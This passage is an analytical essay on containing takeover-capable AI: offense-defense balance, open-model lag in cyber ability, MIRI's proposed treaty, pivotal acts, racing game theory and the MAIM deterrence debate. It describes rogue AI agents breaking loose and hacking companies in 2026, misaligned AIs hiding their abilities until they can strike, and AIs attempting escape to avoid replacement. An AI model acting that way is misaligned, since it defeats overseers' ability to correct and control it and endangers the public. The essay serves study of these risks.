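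The law restricts defenders too. A common hope, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that "good AI" will stop "bad AI". *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines this hope for AIs that are powerful enough to take over the world but obey the people in charge of them. Those people have to obey the law and are liable for damage, so their AI could not legally break into a foreign data centre to delete a rogue system, even if it knew how. Breaking the law anyway could cause a public backlash. A government could give permission, but only for its own territory, and this would probably take more than an hour.

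Careful developers would also be slow to use their own AIs this way, partly because of the same caution that keeps them from causing a disaster. An AI that can hunt another AI across the world's networks would be very dangerous if its makers had misjudged it. They would want to test it for months before giving it that freedom, and the owners of the networks might refuse to let it in.

These are good reasons to expect a rogue AI to beat one well-behaved AI of equal strength, but not a hundred of them. Human criminals can also steal and lie, yet police forces contain most of them because law-abiding people far outnumber them and have far more money. Much defensive work is also legal, since anyone may repair their own software and watch their own network.

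MIRI doubts that having more careful actors would help. *The Problem* argues that a superintelligence could prepare many ways of taking over at once, and that only one has to work. But MIRI is mostly comparing a superintelligence with human defenders. In a nonlocal takeoff, the defenders might have superintelligences of their own, if anyone has learned to control one.

### What defenders have on their side

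Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, hopes that well-behaved AIs can stay ahead of the others. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* describes the idea as using that lead to keep misaligned AIs too weak to endanger the world. The misaligned AIs could keep improving, as long as the defences improved faster. But Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present path. The path he thinks is better requires a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

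The technologist Ramez Naam puts more trust in many actors having AI than in one actor having a lead. In an interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he argues that broad access to AI lets defenders everywhere secure their own systems, and that people should use different companies' AIs to check each other. He worries more about a small group controlling the technology. He said he would change his mind if one AI model by itself posed a material risk of extinction. Byrnes and MIRI are worried about that scenario, so they disagree with Naam largely about what a single AI could do.

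Defenders might also get practice against misaligned AIs that attack before they are strong enough to win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons an AI might do this: it might overestimate its chances, want much less than control of the world, or expect its makers to replace it within months, in which case a poor chance of escape is better than none. MIRI instead expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities until it could strike decisively. Both could be right about different systems, and defenders would then get their practice from the systems worst at hiding.

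How much practice helps depends on how much defenders learn from each attempt. Suppose the first rogue AI has a 10% chance of getting past all defences. If every later one has the same chance, the risk over twenty attempts is about 88%, as in the earlier example of twenty groups. If defenders learn enough from each failed attempt to halve the next one's chance, the total risk never rises above about 19%, however many attempts there are. Learning a little more from each attempt could therefore matter more than starting with strong defences. But this calculation assumes that later AIs are no more capable than the first, and in a takeoff they would be.

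The incidents of 2026 were real early failures. Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Duncan Sabien recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that events had been much worse than the first announcements implied. This supports the view that there will be warnings. But everyone who needed to learn the lesson took about three months to do so, a long time if rivals are only a few months behind.

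### A head start of four to seven months

Computer security is the only field where somebody has measured the defenders' head start. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared two open-weight models with older closed ones. The comparison matters for containment because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release and users can remove its safeguards, so even the most careless person who downloads it can use all its capabilities.

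The institute used 70 short tasks, from beginner's exercises to problems that usually require an expert with over ten years' experience. It also used simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
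| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The overall estimate of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them. The networks also had no human defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

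To see how much a head start of a few months could help defenders, suppose a new closed model can find serious flaws in a program that runs on a million computers, and its maker gives defenders access on the first day. They take a month to find the flaws and another month to write and test patches. Each month after that, half of the computers that are still vulnerable install the patches. If an equally skilled open model appeared after two months, all one million computers would still be vulnerable. After four months, 250,000 would be vulnerable, after seven about 31,000, and after ten about 4,000.

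These rates are invented, but they show why the difference between four months and seven is large. They also show how defence can work without anyone stopping careless actors, because most of the vulnerable targets have been repaired by the time attackers get their model. But a flaw that the defenders missed would leave every computer vulnerable, and some old machines never get repairs. The next closed model will also find new flaws, so the defenders have to start again each time.

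A real test of this began in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing the same month to head off a security crisis. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind, they would have caught up between August and November. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict this, and catching up may have taken longer. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint British and American test found that Kimi K3, a newer open model, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the best American models at offensive tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

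Defenders have no head start against a thief who copies a model on the day its makers finish it instead of waiting for an open model. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, podcast host Rob Wiblin says it is "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing American companies' models.

Careful companies could try to lengthen their head start by going faster. Scott Alexander supports a global pause, but his fallback is for the companies that take safety seriously to build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that people who openly want to win the race and dominate have in practice the same plan, because in both cases the good side accelerates before the bad side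 becomes dangerous.

Moving faster also doesn't extend the leader's lead if rivals can copy each advance four months after the leader makes it. It only brings the danger sooner, which leaves less time for any defence that takes years to build.

### Why the same head start does less in biology

AISI cautions that its cyber results can't be used to infer anything about other abilities. Biology is the most worrying case. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI models now do better than experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. It estimates that open models generally lag behind closed ones by four to eight months. Even if the lag in biology is similar, it doesn't provide as much protection there as it does in cybersecurity.

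Finding a flaw in a program usually shows how to fix it, and once someone has written the fix, a million computers can copy it for almost nothing. Countering a dangerous virus takes more work, because scientists have to develop a vaccine or drug and test it on people, factories have to make it, and nurses have to give it to patients one by one. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first people outside trials received a fully tested vaccine eleven months later, in December. That was extraordinarily fast, and most of the world waited longer.

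A disease can spread a long way in that time. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every week, with nothing to slow the spread, it passes 100 million after twenty weeks. AI might design a vaccine in days, but that would remove only the shortest part of the eleven months.

Defenders can't simply do the slow work early, because they don't know which virus to prepare for. Filtering the air in buildings, storing good masks, checking orders for synthetic DNA and testing sewage for new diseases could all help against a virus that nobody has seen yet. But these measures take years to fund and build, so a head start of a few months makes little difference unless the work is already well under way.

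Attackers face slow steps too, because they need materials, equipment and practical skill, which advice from an AI model doesn't fully replace. These obstacles may be the main reason to hope that careless access to such models won't soon lead to a catastrophe, but they would protect people much less if AI or better equipment made the laboratory work easy.

*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* rejects the idea of a single balance between attack and defence. It adds that nobody can learn by trial and error from an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence. So many careful actors may be able to contain a careless one in computer security but fail to do so in biology, and an attacker can choose which field to attack in.

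### MIRI's turn to an international halt

If defence fails in even one field and no project leads, somebody has to stop dangerous projects before they finish. Only states have the inspectors, courts and armies for that. MIRI, which spent most of its history on technical research, has reached the same conclusion.

MIRI began a new research programme in 2017 and by the end of 2020 considered it largely a failure. In 2023, it moved its main effort to policy and public communication. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It still thought policy work very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of looked worse. At least one person at MIRI disagreed and wanted to keep more of the effort on research.

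In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It also asked for something smaller, an "off switch", meaning laws, plans and controls on computing power that would let governments halt dangerous development later if they decided to. MIRI chose not to build demonstrations of frightening abilities, partly because it thinks it will be too late by the time anyone can demonstrate the worst ones. Critch's plan, by contrast, relies on such demonstrations to persuade governments.

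One critic replied that MIRI's staff seemed to put the chance of extinction above 80%, while the critic put it below 20%. The critic also complained that MIRI made hardly any predictions that people could check before the end of the world. That complaint is fair, because MIRI is asking to close an entire field. But even a 20% chance of extinction would justify drastic measures. The critic needs a much lower figure, or a strong argument that the halt would fail, to reject the proposal on these grounds alone.

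#### What the agreement would do

MIRI's researchers turned the request into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban research leading towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's safe AI systems.

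According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than ten times that. Developers would have to report runs above 10^22 and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move the hardware to a monitored site.

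A limit of 16 H100s seems sensible on a rough calculation. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would need about 18 days to reach the level that developers must report, and about five years to reach the banned level. Anyone cheating would therefore have to hide many more than 16 chips or find a much better method.

Better training methods are the harder problem. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimated, then after about 20 months a training run within the legal limit could achieve what would have taken ten times as much computing power at the start. The treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research on more efficient training and by letting a joint technical body lower the limits. Inspectors can count chips, but a few people with a new algorithm are much harder to find. Scher and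 colleagues think their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but they acknowledge that AI progress could weaken it.

The treaty also answers some of the questions Yudkowsky asked about Critch's proposed immune system. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, members may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the site with cyber or military weapons. They must limit the harm to others and explain their reasons publicly. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. This is more definite than Critch's proposal and much plainer about the possible use of force, but it leaves open how rivals would respond to such a threat.

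#### Whether anyone would sign it

Scher and colleagues say the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and they don't expect governments to adopt it in one step. The United States and China might start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then share information about their most powerful systems, and only later negotiate limits that each can check.

Interest in banning superintelligence grew in 2026. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, reports that British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban it on 8 September, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States. Miotti, who campaigns for a ban, thinks AI companies' calls to pace development are inadequate because slower progress would still end in superintelligence.

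The American elections in November also helped. Wiblin reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks smaller measures could pass sooner, such as tighter controls on chip exports, which might strengthen the American position in any talks with China. Passing a bill is also much easier than agreeing to a treaty that gives Chinese inspectors access to American data centres.

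### Act, process or neither

This treaty looks more like one of Critch's pivotal processes than a pivotal act, because many actors would carry it out instead of one. Two governments would start it, others would join, inspectors would check the sites, and chip makers would have to open their factories.

Abecassis sees the agreement partly as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Allies can fight as one side, which would make the agreement more like a single act, but its executive council decides by unanimous consent, so the coalition can do very little as one actor once Washington and Beijing disagree. An attack by one member on an illegal data centre would be unilateral, but it would stop only one project and so would not be pivotal by itself.

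The treaty also requires no powerful AI. Yudkowsky argued that people could already take any action to stop AI development that requires only ordinary human ability. Governments could sign this treaty today, but they lack the will, and an AI that its makers can't control wouldn't be a safe way to create it.

It is less certain whether the result would be pivotal. On Arbital's strict definition, a delay counts only if somebody has a plan for using the time, and even a world government with strong monitoring is a borderline case. MIRI says the agreement would give the world "breathing room" for research on how to design superhuman minds safely. Yudkowsky and Soares have a more specific plan, which is to raise human intelligence first and let the smarter people work out how to align AI. Arbital counts that kind of enhancement as pivotal, so a halt that lasted long enough to achieve it would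 be part of a pivotal process.

A halt that ended too soon would not be an act or a process in this sense. Any member may leave after twelve months' notice, during which the others may take steps to ensure that it can't build superintelligence after it leaves. That might work against a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China letting inspectors dismantle its data centres before it left.

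## How does preparing for a pivotal act change what rivals do?

An AI company that planned to disable its competitors would have to prepare for years, and its staff, its competitors and several governments could respond to the preparations whether or not the act ever took place. Similarly, a country that gave notice of leaving MIRI's treaty would alarm the other members long before it had built anything.

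### Critch's case against the intention

Critch objects to plans for shutting down other AI projects by force, even if nobody gets hurt. A company might hack its competitors and delete their data, or send out tiny robots to destroy their chips. It might flood the media with AI-written campaigns until its competitors were legally shut down. Or it might demonstrate one of these powers and tell them to shut down "or else".

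He asks readers to imagine running such a company before it has any powerful AI. It has to hire people who will treat the rest of the world as an opponent, or at least put up with colleagues who do. Other institutions notice this and stop cooperating. A feeling of "us against the world" may hold a small team together, but it fades as the team grows and people come and go. New employees who doubt the plan sound like outsiders, so the others start to wonder whether to trust them. The chief executive also worries that people who would break into a competitor's property for the greater good might leave with a copy of the company's AI and use it against the company.

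If the company builds a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them or protect itself. The obvious way to save time is to cut short the work on keeping the AI under control.

Competitors will probably hear of a plan for a pivotal act, because people change jobs. They learn that whoever comes second will have no say over the future or over how to make AI safe, so they race harder. They also have reason to fear being injured if a raid on their hardware goes wrong. Critch expects both the racing and the fear to make them take more risks.

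Critch objects to AI companies planning to build tools for destroying hardware, not to humanity having such tools for emergencies. Most people accept that the police own battering rams, but they would be alarmed if a supermarket chain bought some and said it might need to use them against competitors. This distinction works well within a country, where the government isn't competing with the companies it polices, but less well between countries, where a government with such tools may itself be in the AI race.

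Critch's predictions are plausible, but he has no example of a company that prepared for a pivotal act. He was relieved that the successful AI companies he talked to rejected the idea. One commenter thought his post might increase the distrust by telling more people about these intentions. Another thought a company's original attitude would hardly matter, because an AI that shared its makers' goals would persuade them to drop a bad plan or adopt a good one. On this view, rivals could foresee this, so the attitude wouldn't affect the race either. But rivals can't check whether another company's AI is under control, and most of the harm Critch describes would happen before that AI existed.

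### The race as a game

In a post titled *Claim*, a forum user called yefreitor modeled the worry about racing as a simple game. Two equally capable players each decide whether to race to build powerful AI. Each project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which case each player loses 1. A player gets 1 for building the first safe AI, 0.8 if the rival builds it, and 0 if nobody does.

Suppose that one player is already racing, and that the winner will be able to stop everyone else. Only one AI then matters, so there is only one chance of a catastrophe. The other player can join the race, with an even chance of winning, or yield:

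joining = 0.9 × (1 + 0.8)/2 − 0.1 = 0.71

yielding = 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62

If nobody can stop the others, two racers mean two separate risks. The chance that both projects turn out safe is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the values become

joining = 0.81 × 0.9 − 0.19 = 0.54

yielding = 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62

A believable plan for a pivotal act therefore makes joining the better choice, whereas without one the second player would do better to yield.

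Players can still have a reason to race once pivotal acts are impossible. A player whose rival isn't racing gets 0.8 by racing and 0 by holding back, so somebody should race, and each would like to be the one. If they can't agree on who yields, the stable result is for each to race with a probability of about 91%. Both then race about 82% of the time.

#### What haste adds

When the winner can stop everyone else, adding a second racer doesn't raise the chance of a catastrophe, which stays at 10%. The players' combined payoff also stays the same, at 1.42. The second racer only changes who is likely to win. If two racers can't stop each other, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 19%.

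So the harm from racing to a pivotal act has to come from haste. If both players cut corners and the winner's risk rises from 10% to p, joining is worth 0.9(1 − p) − p. This is more than the 0.62 from yielding until p reaches about 15%. At 14%, each player still does slightly better by joining (0.63 against 0.62), though together they would do better if one of them yielded. Above about 15%, the extra danger would deter a sensible player from joining.

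The result also depends heavily on how much the players mind losing to each other.

| Value of a safe AI built by the rival | If the winner can stop everyone: joining is better until haste raises the risk above | If nobody can stop the others: joining is better only while each project's risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11% | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| 0 | 40% | 33% |

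With a 10% risk per project, players who value a rival's success at less than about 0.64 will race whether or not a pivotal act is possible. The United States and China may well be in that position. A plan to destroy other people's computers probably also makes those people value the planner's success less, which moves them down the table. The plan would then encourage racing in a second way, which is close to what Critch means by fear.

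#### Whether restraint can last

In this game, both players hold back only if the risk is above 50%, because below that a lone racer expects to gain. *Claim* adds that when the winner can stop everyone, even a small chance that the other player races by mistake would always end this restraint. That looks wrong, because with a 60% risk and the other values unchanged, holding back is still the better choice unless the rival's chance of racing exceeds about 83%. The paper warns that software did the algebra and that nobody checked the results carefully.

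The more questionable assumption is that holding back means nobody ever gets powerful AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites researchers who consider the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

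The game becomes a trust dilemma if holding back leads to slower, safer development. Suppose two careful players still have equal chances of being first, but the risk is only 3%. Each then has an expected payoff of about 0.84, which is better than the 0.8 from racing alone. If the winner can stop everyone else, a careful player should stay careful as long as it thinks its rival is less than about 32% likely to be racing. A leaked plan for a pivotal act could raise that estimate from 20% to 50% and start a race that neither side wanted. These figures are invented, but they show how intending to carry out a pivotal act could do damage even if nobody acted on the intention.

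*pause from behind losing heroically* points out that when a race has a clear leader, a laggard with no chance of winning should pause, because it will lose either way and pausing lowers the risk of an AI takeover. Under some further conditions, the leader should then pause as well. The pressure to race is therefore greatest between near equals, and the leading companies in 2026 were only weeks apart. But a laggard that expects the leader to destroy its hardware could instead attack first.

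### Deterrence between states

States have more ways to attack than companies do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would try to stop another from using AI to gain control of the world. If the leader lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate its rivals. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it finishes, whichever outcome they expect.

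The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would start by spying on the project. It could then bribe or threaten employees into tampering with training data, or hack the system so that its chips failed more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and then use missiles. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

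This thinking has precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In both cases, fear of a rising rival led people to consider a preventive attack, but neither attack happened, so these cases don't show that states carry out such plans.

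If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a local takeoff is much harder to complete than to start. Suppose a leader needs four months to get its AI under control and carry out a pivotal act. If rivals have a 10% chance each month of detecting and disabling the project, the leader has about a 66% chance of finishing. At 30% a month, that chance falls to about 24%. A project would then need enough lead time and secrecy to finish, but secrecy makes other states nervous.

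Nuclear deterrence can wait until after an attack, but deterrence against an AI project can't. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why with a formula for how valuable victory must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is what the attacker loses by acting. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize has to be at least about 12 to make a strike with a 90% chance of success worthwhile, and at least 910 if the chance is 10%. Weapons that survive a first strike therefore make peace safer. In the paper's AI race, the loser has no such weapons, because a leader with a controlled AGI dominates it completely. If the leader loses control, the loser is ruined too. A threat to sabotage the project therefore has to work before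 the project succeeds.

#### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is already the default, but that states need to maintain it. States should tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage and what form it would take, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They should build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from bids for dominance. They could also agree on off-switches that they control jointly. The standoff is meant to give states time to reach agreements like these, not to last for decades.

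It also requires the projects to remain vulnerable. The precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each could still hurt the other. Keeping projects vulnerable conflicts with Eth and Davidson's call for strong security, because no government could quietly sabotage a company whose security it could not penetrate.

### Why the threat might fail

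Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think the comparison with nuclear weapons fails on nearly every point. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A state may not see a rival's progress or understand what it means. If an AI carries out an attack, the victim may not know whom to punish. Sabotage can also fail because a project can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere.

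The threats may not be believable either. In 2018 the United States warned that it might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to some risk of nuclear war. The United States could also reject the standoff by hardening its data centres, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed rules.

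Defenders of MAIM replied in the comments that full automation of AI research could serve as a red line, since thousands of AIs would have to work for months, giving spies time to notice and react. This is a good answer if automation arrives suddenly, but by Anthropic's estimate, the share of its research led by Claude grew over several months. A rival watching such a rise would have to decide what percentage justified a war.

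Rivals may not know how far along a project is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. A software intelligence explosion would be especially hard to see from outside. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that sabotage prevents superintelligence only if states can recognise some earlier stage and stop the project there.

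Better defences could make matters worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, favour deterrence over racing, partly because mutual threats slow both sides down. But they warn that if projects become resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles will be the only way left to stop them, and the situation will become dangerously unstable. A state that can only do nothing or bomb a data centre is more likely to make a disastrous choice than one that can also sabotage the chips.

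In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics by arguing that the tension comes from building superintelligence at all and would exist without MAIM. That is probably true, but it means MAIM describes the danger as much as it remedies it. Sabotage might delay a dangerous project several times and then start a war the next time.

#### Talk of winning

In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, which is the kind of bid that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attack. They object that satellites could easily find such a project, and that China would be unlikely to wait for it to succeed.

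*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American bid to beat China to dominance could provoke it into racing. Critch makes the same argument about companies. Some analysts worry that AI could find a country's hidden nuclear submarines or stop all its missiles, while others expect cheap countermeasures to prevent this. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of this kind could make states quick to attack in a crisis. A leader that did not intend to disarm its rivals would still have to convince them of that.

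Two RAND proposals are meant to make being behind in AI less frightening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, and want to avoid disrupting American progress. A country whose weapons and infrastructure could survive whatever its rival built would have less reason to race or attack. Resilience is less reassuring if the danger is an AI that nobody controls, because even Yudkowsky's critics don't know how much a country would have to withstand.

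### Bensinger on stigma

Bensinger thinks Critch's argument could itself do harm by making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. He believes that most of humanity's hope lies in somebody carrying one out, but he addresses his reply to people who find that unlikely. Even if there is only a 10% chance that a pivotal act will prove necessary, he argues, shunning everyone who works on the idea means giving up on the cases where one is needed.

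Bensinger also thinks a taboo would make people even less candid about pivotal acts than they already are. The need for an act might then become obvious only when some project had a powerful AI and just a few months to use it. Its leaders would have to improvise, and Bensinger thinks a rushed plan is much more likely to end in disaster than one people had criticised for decades. He wants researchers to compare scenarios, estimate probabilities and work out fallback plans in public.

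Gentle, gradual plans can carry a stigma too. One critic of pivotal acts agreed that outsiders would find many of the pivotal act proposals suspicious, but thought people on LessWrong were more likely to dismiss gradual plans as too optimistic.

Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether preparation is worth its side effects. Suppose an act is necessary in one future in ten. Preparation raises the chance of survival by 15 percentage points in that future, but lowers it by 2 points in each of the other nine because rivals race harder. Averaged across all ten, the gain is 1.5 points and the loss is 1.8, so preparing does slightly more harm than good. If the loss in each of the other nine were only 1 point, preparing would be worthwhile.

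Much of the disagreement goes away if people separate studying pivotal acts from planning to carry one out. The worst effects Critch describes arise when a company hires and organises itself to carry out a pivotal act. A university or a government could examine the options without giving any AI company a reason to fear a raid. But a published study wouldn't give a project the trained staff or tested equipment it would need within months, and preparing them would bring back the distrust. If a study were detailed enough to help a careful project, the project's rivals could also use it to learn what to defend against.
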